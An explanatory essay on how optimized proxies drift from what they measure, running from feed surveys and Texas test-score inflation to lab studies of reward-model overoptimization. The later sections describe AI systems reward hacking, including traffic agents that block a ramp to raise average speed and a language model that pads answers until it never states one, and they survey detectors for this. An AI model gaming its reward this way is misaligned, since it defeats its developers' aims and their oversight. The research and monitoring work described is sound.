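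Surveys by outsiders don't depend on the company's cooperation and can include people who have left a platform. *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* reports that the share of US adults with a recent negative experience on at least one platform they used fell from one in three to 26.75% in a year. But outsiders have no random holdout group, so a trend like this can't show whether the platforms caused the improvement.

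### When the answers become the target

A survey can give an independent warning only while nobody is optimizing for its answers. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey question that researchers at Meta created and then built into a video feed's ranking. The question asks people how likely they are to return to the platform for more posts like the one they have just seen.

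The researchers judged the question partly by how well it predicted whether someone would come back the next day. Adding the answers to a prediction model raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Two other questions, about whether a video was worth the viewer's time and whether it matched their interests, did not significantly improve it. This is a sensible reason for a company that wants return visits to prefer the new question. But an analyst looking for harms that return visits don't reflect has reason to keep the other two, because a viewer who has stayed up until two in the morning, and knows they will do it again tomorrow, can truthfully answer "very likely" to the new one.

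Bakhshi and colleagues then trained a second model to predict the answers for videos nobody had been asked about. The feed promotes videos with high predicted scores and demotes those with low ones. After that, rising scores may mean that people value the feed more, or only that the ranking has become better at finding videos that score well.

There is a good case for using surveys this way, since asking people what they think does little good if the company never acts on their answers. In a 14-day experiment, the new ranking reduced reported content by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%, while sessions per user rose by 0.03%. The survey answers were especially informative about people who had left few other signals of what they liked. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, including predicted answers to a "worth your time" question in the ranking of political posts reduced views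 of misinformation by 12%. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also supports adding a neglected value to the proxy.

In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) describe a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, that continually trains its ranking on answers to "Are you satisfied with this video?" They argue that clicks and watch time are noisy signs of satisfaction, so a direct answer is worth having even when it is rare. The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those produce a response. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so the survey misses people who dislike a video enough to skip it at once.

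With so few answers, a ranking system has to rely mostly on predictions. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlated with people's real answers at only about 0.2. Such predictions may still improve a feed, but an optimizer can raise the predicted answer a lot without improving the real one. Meta or Kuaishou could check for this by continuing to survey a random sample of viewers. That would reveal a bad prediction, but not a value that the survey question leaves out.

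A survey can become a less independent check on a feed even if its answers are never used in ranking. According to Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, Pinterest uses survey answers about qualities such as "inspiration" to evaluate new models before launch. If teams launch only the versions that score well, they are still optimizing for the answers, though more slowly than a system that trains on them every day. A company could keep an independent check by using one question for ranking and launch decisions and keeping another out of both, but it would give up any improvement the second question could have brought to the feed.

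## Tracking the optimized score against an independent measure

A survey question that a company keeps out of ranking and launch decisions is a held-out measure, since nobody trains on it or tries to raise it. A single reading is hard to interpret because nobody knows what the right level would be, but the measure becomes useful when compared with the optimized score over time. If the two rise together, the score probably still reflects what people want. If the score keeps rising while the held-out measure stalls, something the score leaves out may be getting worse. Education researchers have made this comparison for decades, because schools are under pressure to raise test scores and the tests cover only part of what children need to learn.

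### Two tests in Texas

In the 1990s, Texas students had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate from high school. Their scores also affected teachers' and principals' evaluations, and sometimes their pay. The scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test with no rewards or penalties. Only a sample of schools takes NAEP, and each student answers only some of its questions, so teachers have little reason to prepare students for it.

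Between 1994 and 1998, Texas fourth graders' reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white students and 0.15 for students of color. On TAAS they rose by 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the group. NAEP reading scores also rose across the country, so Texas's improvement on NAEP was not unusual. In 1998, white students' average NAEP reading score was one standard deviation above black students', and the gap had widened slightly since 1994. On TAAS the gap was about half as large and had shrunk substantially.

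Some of the progress was real. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas's NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations over four years, well above the national gain, though TAAS scores rose even more. The gap between two measures can therefore widen even when there is real improvement.

The paper came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. According to Education Next's *RAND versus RAND*, it seemed to contradict an earlier study, also from the research organization RAND, that celebrated Texas's NAEP results. The two studies could both be right, because the earlier one compared Texas with other states after adjusting for students' backgrounds. Texas students could do well for their backgrounds while TAAS exaggerated how fast they were improving.

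Klein and colleagues did not know why scores on the two tests diverged. They suspected narrow test preparation, since Texas released the questions after each test and the next year's questions looked much the same. NAEP may also cover somewhat different skills, and students may not try as hard when nothing depends on the result. Constant low effort would not distort the trend, but a decline in effort over those four years could have hidden a real gain.

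The researchers also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the students took TAAS.

| Pair of tests | Correlation across students | Correlation across schools |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice science and open-ended mathematics | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| TAAS mathematics and open-ended mathematics | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| TAAS reading and hands-on science | 0.53 | 0.13 |

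Averaging scores within each school usually raises correlations because it removes much of the chance error, but the correlations with TAAS almost disappeared. With only 20 schools, the 95% interval around 0.02 is wide, from about −0.43 to 0.46, but the interval around 0.78 runs from 0.52 to 0.91, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Unequal coaching could. If some schools coached much more than others, their averages would rise for reasons unrelated to learning, while stronger students within each school would still outscore weaker ones. The schools were not a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from them. Still, people should check a proxy at the level where they make decisions about it. For a feed, that means comparing versions of the product as well as individual users.

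### Audit questions inside the real test

NAEP is an imperfect check on state tests because it covers only three grades, isn't given every year, and reports scores on a different scale. In *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, Koretz and Béguin (2010) proposed building the check into the high-stakes test by hiding a few audit items among the ordinary questions. Audit items test relevant skills but avoid the patterns that make the ordinary questions predictable.

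Apart from cheating, teachers have two main ways to raise scores faster than learning. In reallocation, they spend more time on topics that the test covers and less on topics that it omits. In coaching, they teach unimportant details of the test. For example, questions about Pythagoras' theorem usually have whole-number answers, so one test-preparation book told students to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A student can get the right answer this way without understanding the theorem.

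Koretz and Béguin recommend a different kind of audit item for each problem. Content audit items test important topics that the ordinary questions skip, while style audit items test familiar topics in unfamiliar ways, such as a Pythagoras question whose answer isn't a whole number. Content items are more relevant to neglected values, because reallocation works just like the depletion of an omitted attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but somebody has to notice that a topic is missing before they can write an item for it.

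The state has to include audit items from a test's first year to get a baseline, which is hard because it doesn't yet know which patterns teachers will exploit. Suppose students in the first year answer 60% of ordinary questions and 50% of audit items correctly, and students three years later answer 70% and 52%. The audit items were ten points harder from the start, so only the other eight points of the later 18-point gap suggest inflation. Teachers may also learn to expect the audit items, though rotating several sets of them would reduce that risk.

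If the state adds audit items later, it can aim them at patterns that teachers already exploit, but it can't tell how much of the 18-point gap is inflation. It can still compare schools. If the gap is 22 points in schools under heavy pressure and 14 points elsewhere, the difficulty of the audit items is unlikely to explain the 8-point difference.

Koretz and Béguin consider it impractical to make every question unpredictable. Doing so would require many new questions, and testing agencies need some repetition to compare scores from different years.

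### What the pilots found

*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports the first three trials of whether audit items could detect score inflation, run on New York State's mathematics tests for grades four, seven and eight. The researchers already knew that the scores were inflated, because the average eighth-grade score had risen nearly seven times as much in the testing program's first three years as the state's NAEP score did over a four-year period spanning those years.

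The researchers had no baseline from the program's first year, so they compared groups of students. Schools often concentrate on students just below the pass mark, because getting them over it counts most towards the school's results. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) lists this practice, called triage, among the unintended consequences of accountability testing, along with inflated scores and a narrowed curriculum. If test preparation was inflating scores, the gap between scores on ordinary questions and scores on audit items should have been especially large for students who had been just below the mark a year earlier.

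In grade four they did, in all seven samples with data reliable enough to analyse, and the difference was significant at the 0.1% level in six of them. Results in the other grades were weaker. In most of the grade-seven versions, the audit items were hardly more difficult than the ordinary ones, which suggests that they were too similar to work as audits. In two trials, each student saw only four or six audit items, so individual gaps were very noisy. In one case, the state seems to have made the ordinary test less predictable, which left little contrast for the audit items to reveal. An audit may therefore find nothing either because the scores are sound or because the audit is too weak.

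Few places seem to have adopted the idea. Koretz and Béguin had predicted political resistance because everyone in the system benefits from large gains and audit items can't make the gains look larger. A critical compilation in Nonpartisan Education Review quotes Koretz as writing in 2020 that such redesigns "have sparked little additional research and have not affected practice".

### A widening gap or a falling correlation

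The owners of a video feed could do something similar by asking a random sample of viewers every morning how glad they are about the way they spent the previous evening, and never using the answers for ranking or launch decisions. The question covers lost sleep even though it doesn't mention it.

The owners could track the gap between the gain in watch time and the gain in viewers' answers, measuring both in standard deviations from the same starting date. For white fourth graders' reading in Texas, the gain after four years was 0.31 on the optimized test and 0.13 on the independent one, a gap of 0.18. The owners could also track the correlation between the two measures across viewers. If people who watch more used to be gladder about their evenings but no longer are, watch time has become a worse proxy.

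Either method can miss a change that the other detects. If coaching adds ten points to every student's score, the gap widens but the correlation stays the same. If a new version of the feed improves some viewers' evenings and spoils others', the average may not change even though the correlation falls.

Tracking a correlation takes a fair amount of data. The standard method first transforms each correlation r into artanh(r), the inverse hyperbolic tangent, whose chance error depends almost entirely on the sample size. The number of paired observations required in each of two periods is then

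n = 3 + 2(z_α + z_β)² / (artanh r₁ − artanh r₂)²

A paired observation is one viewer's watch time together with the same viewer's answer. With a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.842. For a correlation that starts at 0.5, the formula gives:

| Correlation falls to | Paired observations in each period |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 80 |
| 0.3 | About 275 |
| 0.4 | About 1,000 |
| 0.45 | About 3,800 |

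Collecting 275 answers is easy for a large platform but difficult if each one requires an hour of an expert's time. Noise in the held-out measure increases the number needed. If half of the variation in the answers is noise, correlations that would be 0.5 and 0.3 without noise will appear as only about 0.35 and 0.21, and the owners will need about 665 pairs in each period.

A falling correlation can also be a false alarm. Suppose the feed becomes so good at holding attention that nearly everyone watches for about the same time, and the spread in watch time halves, but each extra hour still has the same effect on how people feel. The correlation would drop from 0.5 to 0.28. The owners should therefore also check the slope, which is how much the answers change for each extra hour of viewing, and which would stay the same in this case.

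Evaluators also need fresh data from the current system. Ho and Polikoff credit Koretz and Hamilton with showing that evidence of a test's validity from low-stakes use is not enough to justify high-stakes use. In Gans's language-model example, a random sample of 275 outputs taken before optimization would contain only five or six copies of the worst answer. Evaluators can find such cases sooner by oversampling high-scoring outputs, as long as they sample the same way each time. Researchers who train models on learned rewards can track the full relation between the reward and the independent measure as optimization proceeds.

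### Why monitoring inputs is not enough

Engineers who run prediction models usually watch for drift, a change in the data since they built or last checked the model. It comes in three kinds:

- Input drift is a change in what goes into the model, such as the mix of videos and viewers.
- Output drift is a change in the model's predictions or choices.
- Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the true outcome.

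Input and output drift are easy to monitor because the system already records its own inputs and outputs. Detecting concept drift requires measuring the true outcome, which usually takes longer and costs more.

Suppose a model predicts whether viewers will be glad they watched a video late in the evening. Views are split evenly between comedy clips and documentaries, and this split stays the same from January to July.

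| Type of video | Predicted to be glad, both months | Actually glad in January | Actually glad in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy clips | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Documentaries | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| All videos | 70% | 70% | 55% |

An input monitor shows the same mix of videos in both months, and an output monitor shows the same average prediction of 70%. Neither raises an alert, even though the share of viewers who are glad falls by 15 percentage points. About 160 new answers in each month would be enough to detect the drop.

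The relation between videos and satisfaction can change even if viewers' tastes stay the same. If viewers slept eight hours a night in January and six in July, the same clip at the same hour could leave them less satisfied in July. The model has no data on sleep, so engineers would see the relation change for no apparent reason. Apparent concept drift can therefore be input drift in a variable that nobody recorded.

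Input monitors can also give false alarms. For example, many viewers switch to sport during a World Cup, which can trigger an alarm even if they are as happy with the feed as ever. The monitors are still useful for deciding when to collect new answers. If an optimizer has started choosing videos that were rare at the last check, the results of that check are now weak evidence about the feed.

### Adding up small deviations

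Suppose the owners calculate the gap between watch time and the morning answers every week. If they compare only one week with another, a small, lasting change is hard to distinguish from noise. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence as it arrives:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is how far this week's gap is above its usual level, in standard errors. Subtracting the allowance k each week keeps ordinary noise from building up, and analysts often set k at half the shift they want to detect. The sum S_t can't fall below zero, so a long run of good weeks doesn't delay a later alarm. The chart gives an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold, h.

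With k = 0.5 and h = 4, a short series might look like this:

| Week | x_t | S_t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| 11 | 1.3 | 4.6 (alarm) |

The gap starts to widen in week 5, and the alarm comes in week 11. No single week is more than 1.6 standard errors above normal, so owners who waited for a reading above 2 standard errors would have missed the change. If they question 100 viewers a week and the two measures correlate at 0.5, one standard error is 0.1 standard deviations, and the chart has detected an average widening of about 0.12 standard deviations.

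A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. For independent, normally distributed weekly readings and k = 0.5, a standard approximation gives these averages:

| Threshold (h) | Weeks until a false alarm if nothing changes | Weeks to detect a shift of one standard error | Weeks to detect a shift of half a standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 | 6 | 17 |
| 4 | 338 | 8 | 27 |
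| 5 | 938 | 10 | 38 |

Raising the CUSUM threshold h from 3 to 5 makes false alarms about eight times rarer and delays the detection of a one-standard-error shift by about four weeks. That is a good trade unless the harm from four more weeks would be severe. With h = 4, a CUSUM detects the same shift in eight weeks on average. A rule that checks each week separately against a limit of 2.75 standard errors gives false alarms about as rarely, but takes 25 weeks on average to detect the shift.

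With 50 independent charts and a threshold of 4, one of them will give a false alarm about every seven weeks. And if viewers were already losing too much sleep when the owners set the usual level, the chart won't give an alarm unless the loss gets worse.

The meaning of an alarm also depends on what the owners track. In the ten-hour night example, sleep starts to fall with the first hour of video, while viewers still gain from watching. A sensitive chart of sleep could therefore give an alarm before sleep becomes the binding constraint. A chart of overall welfare would probably give an alarm too late, because welfare hardly changes near its peak. Neither chart measures what another hour of sleep is worth compared with another hour of video.

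### Signs of a high price

Growth economists look for that relative worth in people's behaviour. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) used the price of credit to distinguish Brazil's problem from El Salvador's. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) sets out four signs of a binding constraint. Each sign has a plausible equivalent in the behaviour of a feed's users, but that behaviour could also have other causes.

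| Sign | In an economy | Among a feed's users | Another possible cause among users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scarce factor has a high price | Borrowers pay very high interest rates | Viewers pay for an app that locks them out at night | The app has a clever advertising campaign |
| Relaxing the constraint has a large effect | Investment jumps when credit becomes available | Viewers feel much better the day after a late-night outage | The outage came before a holiday |
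| People work around the constraint | Firms buy generators because the power grid is unreliable | Viewers delete the app on Sunday and reinstall it on Friday | They use a different device during the week |
| Those who need the factor least do best | Businesses that need little credit thrive | People who can sleep late stay, while those with early shifts leave | People with early shifts have less free time |

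Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner illustrate the last sign with a desert that has many camels and few hippos, which suggests that water is scarce. A company that surveys only its current users may not learn what its product lacks, because the people who most needed the missing feature may have left or never signed up.

The most convincing sign that a constraint is binding is an improvement when it is relaxed, because this comes closest to an experiment. A lack of improvement is evidence that something else is binding, as El Salvador's remittances were evidence against a shortage of savings. If an outage gives viewers an extra hour in bed and they feel no better the next day, sleep is less likely to be the binding constraint. The owners could also switch off late-night recommendations for a random group and measure the effect properly.

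This kind of inference is loose. None of the signs has an agreed threshold, and an analyst who already suspects that sleep is the binding constraint can easily read the evidence as support. The signs may also share a cause. Suppose the owners think there is a 5% chance that sleep is the binding constraint, and each sign is twice as likely to appear if it is. Four independent signs would raise the chance to 46%. But if one widely read newspaper story about screen time caused all four, they would count as a single sign and raise it only to about 10%.

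The owners can guard against this by writing down beforehand what they would expect to see if sleep were not the problem, and by checking whether the same signs appear for other values, such as privacy. Even then, the signs are more useful for choosing what to measure next than for triggering an alarm. They can also appear outside feeds, for example when users keep telling a chat assistant to be brief.

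### Critical slowing down

All of these methods require somebody to choose a measure or suspect a particular value. Some natural systems seem to give a warning sign that requires neither. A shallow lake can stay clear for years while fertilizer washes into it, then suddenly turn murky. In *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) explain that a system approaching such a tipping point recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, which they call critical slowing down.

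A simple model shows how to detect it from ordinary fluctuations. Let y_t be the system's distance from its normal state, and suppose that

y_{t+1} = a·y_t + noise

where a is the share of a disturbance that remains after one period. As recovery slows, a approaches 1, and each reading becomes more similar to the one before it. The fluctuations also grow, because their variance is the variance of the noise divided by 1 − a². If a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples. An analyst can observe both changes without knowing what is causing them.

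The method works because the forces that return the lake to its clear state weaken as it nears the tipping point. A value can become the binding constraint without any such weakening. In the ten-hour night, every extra hour of video adds one hour to the score, both before and after the crossing at two hours. The optimizer responds only to the score, not to what the viewing is worth, so watch time shouldn't fluctuate differently once sleep is worth more than video.

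Even near a real tipping point, detecting a rise in *a* from 0.5 to 0.7 requires roughly 250 readings before the change and 250 after it, which is nearly ten years of weekly data or about 16 months of daily data. A sudden shock can also push a system past its tipping point with no warning, and fluctuations can grow simply because the disturbances have become larger.

A platform may still have tipping points. If people stay mainly because their friends do, lost trust may have little visible effect until enough of them leave, and then many others may follow at once. Slower recovery from small disturbances, such as a brief outage, might give some warning. But by then, the people who leave may have been worse off for years.

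## Laboratory experiments on learned reward models

The owners of a video feed never learn exactly how much good an evening of viewing did, so they can't check whether an alarm was right. In the laboratory, researchers who train language models can avoid this problem by using one model in place of human judgement. They can then score as many answers as they like with that model, and plot the full relation between its scores and the proxy scores they optimize.

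### From comparisons to a reward

Developers usually start with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. They then train it on human judgements in three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these comparisons.
2. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a single number, r.
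3. Developers optimize the first model, now called the policy, to produce answers with high rewards.

The usual rule for fitting the reward model is

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the rule predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. For a two-point lead, the prediction is 88%. Developers need the reward model because training produces too many answers for people to rate, but the model is only a proxy for people's judgement.

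There are two common ways to optimize against a learned reward model. Reinforcement learning changes the policy in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Best-of-n selection doesn't change the policy, but generates n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward.

Researchers measure how far either method has moved from the starting model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

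KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) is the optimized system's probability, and the sum covers all possible answers. If the probabilities haven't changed, the KL divergence is zero. If a model used to give two answers equally often and now always gives the first, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand. Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the optimized system close to the starting model.

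### The gold score rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of what happens as this distance grows. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons, and treated its scores as the truth. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, used most of the labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized policies against those smaller models.

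The smaller model's reward kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting model's average gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

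The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b ln d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). The constants in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern Gao and colleagues found, in which the gold score rises more slowly with distance under reinforcement learning and reaches a higher peak.

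| d | KL divergence | Answers per prompt for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n (a = 1, b = 0.2) | Gold score, reinforcement learning (a = 0.6, b = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 | 1.39 |
| 7.4 | 55 | Not feasible | – | 1.48 |
| 12 | 144 | Not feasible | – | 1.24 |

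The best-of-n peak is at 1/(2 × 0.2) = 2.5, and the reinforcement-learning peak is at exp(0.6/0.2 − 1) = e², or about 7.4. Both peaks are flat, like the welfare peak in the four-value feed. Someone who can only detect a fall of at least 5% in the gold score would not notice the decline until best-of-n had gone from 1,400 answers per prompt to about 31,500.

For the gold score to fall, the reward model has to err systematically as the answers become less like those it was trained on. Random error can't explain the fall. If the reward is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then answers whose reward is one point higher still have a gold score half a point higher on average. A systematic error could arise if longer answers are better throughout the training data and the reward model keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.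 Gao and colleagues think that failures like this account for most of the b term.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so policies could move further before the gold score peaked. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalizing KL divergence gave no better gold score at a given KL divergence than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

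The pattern also appears when developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges the answers. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for the effect of extra data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and a policy can do no better than choose the best of those it knows something about. If the gold scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of 2M answers grows only with the square root of the logarithm of M. A separate argument limits the gain to a multiple of the square root of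 the KL divergence. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

√min(ln M, KL)

They tested the part of this rule that concerns data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and it explained at least 94% of the variation in peak gold scores. With the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fit equally well. If the gain is proportional to √ln M, then a 500-fold increase in data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises it by only about 40%. The rule also implies that developers risk overoptimization if they let the distance a policy moves grow faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

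### Sudden changes in behaviour

A smooth curve gives developers some chance of noticing that gains are shrinking. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases where developers would get much less warning. They wrote nine flawed rewards by hand for four simulations: road traffic, a COVID outbreak, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They trained agents of different sizes, and in some tests varied the training time, the precision of the agents' actions or the quality of their observations.

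In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as agents became more capable. In four of those, it fell sharply at a particular size because larger agents behaved differently. In one traffic simulation, for example, the goal was short commutes but the proxy was average speed. Smaller agents learned to merge their cars onto a highway, slightly slowing the traffic already there. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because most of the cars were on the highway, but left the people on the ramp stuck. Nobody could have predicted this by extending the trend from the smaller agents. Because behavior can change abruptly with size, checking one model doesn't establish that a larger one trained on the same reward will behave similarly.

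Two of the simulations used a proxy that left out a value. One was the COVID simulation, whose proxy covered health and the economy but not political cost. Larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, before many people were visibly ill. This kept hospital use and average restrictions low, but it caused a sudden drop in the true reward, which counted the political cost of strict rules without visible need.

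In the insulin simulation, the proxy was medical risk and the omitted value was money. Larger agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues price an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. For a patient who cares only about cost, preventing one visit is therefore worth at most about 4,200 extra units. The larger agents exceeded that limit, but their behaviour did not change suddenly.

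Pan and colleagues also tested whether a detector could identify harmful agents without access to the true reward. Each detector compared an agent with a smaller one that people had already checked. It measured the Jensen–Shannon or Hellinger distance between the two agents' action probabilities at each step, then took the average or range of these distances over the whole run. The table gives the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

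| Flaw in the proxy | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic: one goal has the wrong weight | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic: covers only part of the road | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic: speed replaces commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck: one goal has the wrong weight | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
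| COVID: political cost missing | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The 88.1% for COVID is encouraging because it concerns a value the proxy omitted. An agent that differs from the checked one only at a few critical moments could have a large range but an ordinary average, which may be why the range did best there. But the test included only 13 agents, six of them harmful, so 88.1% means 37 of 42 pairs were ranked correctly. The same detector did close to chance on another task, and a developer without the true reward wouldn't know which of the three to trust. The method also needs a checked agent for comparison, and people who never thought about political cost could approve an agent that already neglects it.

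### Choosing how hard to select

Developers who have some true scores can estimate where the true score will peak instead of waiting for it to decline. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) do this in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* for best-of-n and related methods, which apply the reward when the model answers a prompt and need no further training.

Let u be an answer's percentile by reward, from 0 to 1, among the answers the starting model would give. The answer that best-of-n selects has the probability density nuⁿ⁻¹, which concentrates near 1 as n grows. Suppose that an answer's true quality is u − u¹⁰⁰. Quality then rises with reward up to about the 95th percentile and falls to zero at the very top. The average quality of the selected answer is

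n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100)

This is 0.49 for a single answer, 0.82 for the best of ten, 0.49 again for the best of a hundred and 0.09 for the best of a thousand. The reward model ranks most answers correctly, but selecting from a large number of answers mostly returns the few it ranks wrongly.

Khalaf and colleagues proved that under fairly general conditions, the average true reward can have at most one turning point as n grows. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for that point using a sample of answers that have both reward-model scores and true scores. Developers can get the true scores from a better but more expensive judge, and need to do this only once.

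The same paper also covers a softer version of best-of-n, which sometimes chooses an answer other than the top one. A parameter λ controls how strongly it favours high rewards. As λ increases, the average true reward stops rising when

covariance(true reward, u) = 0

among the answers that the system currently selects. While the covariance is positive, selecting slightly harder improves the answers. This gives an exact reason for repeating the correlation check on the optimized system's own outputs.

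One experiment made the reward and the true score disagree on only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. Starting at around 50 answers per prompt, the softer method with a well-chosen λ improved the average true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tracked a similar correlation throughout a training run. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions with a handwritten reward for citations, legal jargon and length. The reward rose steadily, but accuracy on new questions fell from 50% to 7.2%, mainly because the model stopped giving properly formatted answers. Long responses scored well, so the model reached its 256-token limit before writing the line with its answer.

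The rolling correlation between the reward and the true score stayed near zero and ended at −0.020. This correctly showed that a higher reward did not mean better answers, but calculating the correlation requires the right answer to every question. The true score on its own also did not show the problem clearly. It gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so the model's average on new questions fell only from 0.10 to about 0.035 while its accuracy collapsed. Developers could have seen the problem sooner, without knowing the right answers, by noticing that nearly every response had reached the length limit.

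### Alarms that need no true score

The simplest warning signal of this kind is the KL divergence itself, but Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that it measures the size of a change and not its direction. A policy can learn to flatter people with only a small increase in KL divergence, and a large increase may reflect real improvement. Newer methods therefore examine the internals of the reward model or the policy, or compare several reward models.

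Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look inside the reward model. Theirs first compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, S, and then calculates the reward from S. Training aims to maximize

I(S; Y) − βI(X; S | Y)

where X is the answer, Y is the judge's choice, I is mutual information (how much one thing reveals about another) and β sets the strength of the compression. The first term keeps information that helps predict the judge's choices, and the second discards the rest.

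The researchers record where the starting model's answers fall in this compressed space. They then measure how far each new answer is from the centre of those points, allowing for how the points are spread, and flag it if fewer than 1% of the starting model's answers would be that far out. The alarm is the share of new answers flagged.

In experiments with four language models, the share of outliers stayed low early in reinforcement learning and then rose sharply. The outliers matched the answers that GPT-4 flagged as reward hacking, which is useful evidence for an alarm that works during training. But GPT-4 checked for familiar problems, such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition, so the match doesn't show that the alarm detects unfamiliar ones. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation were not a reliable sign of reward hacking, so developers can't simply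 add this test to an existing reward model.

Miao and colleagues also penalized outliers during training, which improved the results further. But this penalty makes the alarm less informative, just as survey answers become less informative once they feed into a ranking.

Other researchers look at the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while writing an answer. Wang and colleagues describe an alarm that tracks the total size of these numbers in the policy's final layer. In the work they review, this total dropped sharply as reward hacking began, apparently because the policy's answers depended less on the details of the prompt and more on a template that scored well. The alarm takes little extra computation because the policy computes these numbers anyway.

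Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, use hidden states to correct the reward rather than to detect a problem. They found that answers with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than answers with different labels, especially in the deeper layers. They therefore feed the hidden states into the reward model and update a small part of that model after each round of training, so that it adapts as the policy changes. This raised the policy's win rate on a standard test of chat answers by 5.2% to 8.0%. The update treats the reward model's own highest- and lowest-scoring answers as the better and worse of a pair, so it needs no new human labels but also adds no new information about what people want.

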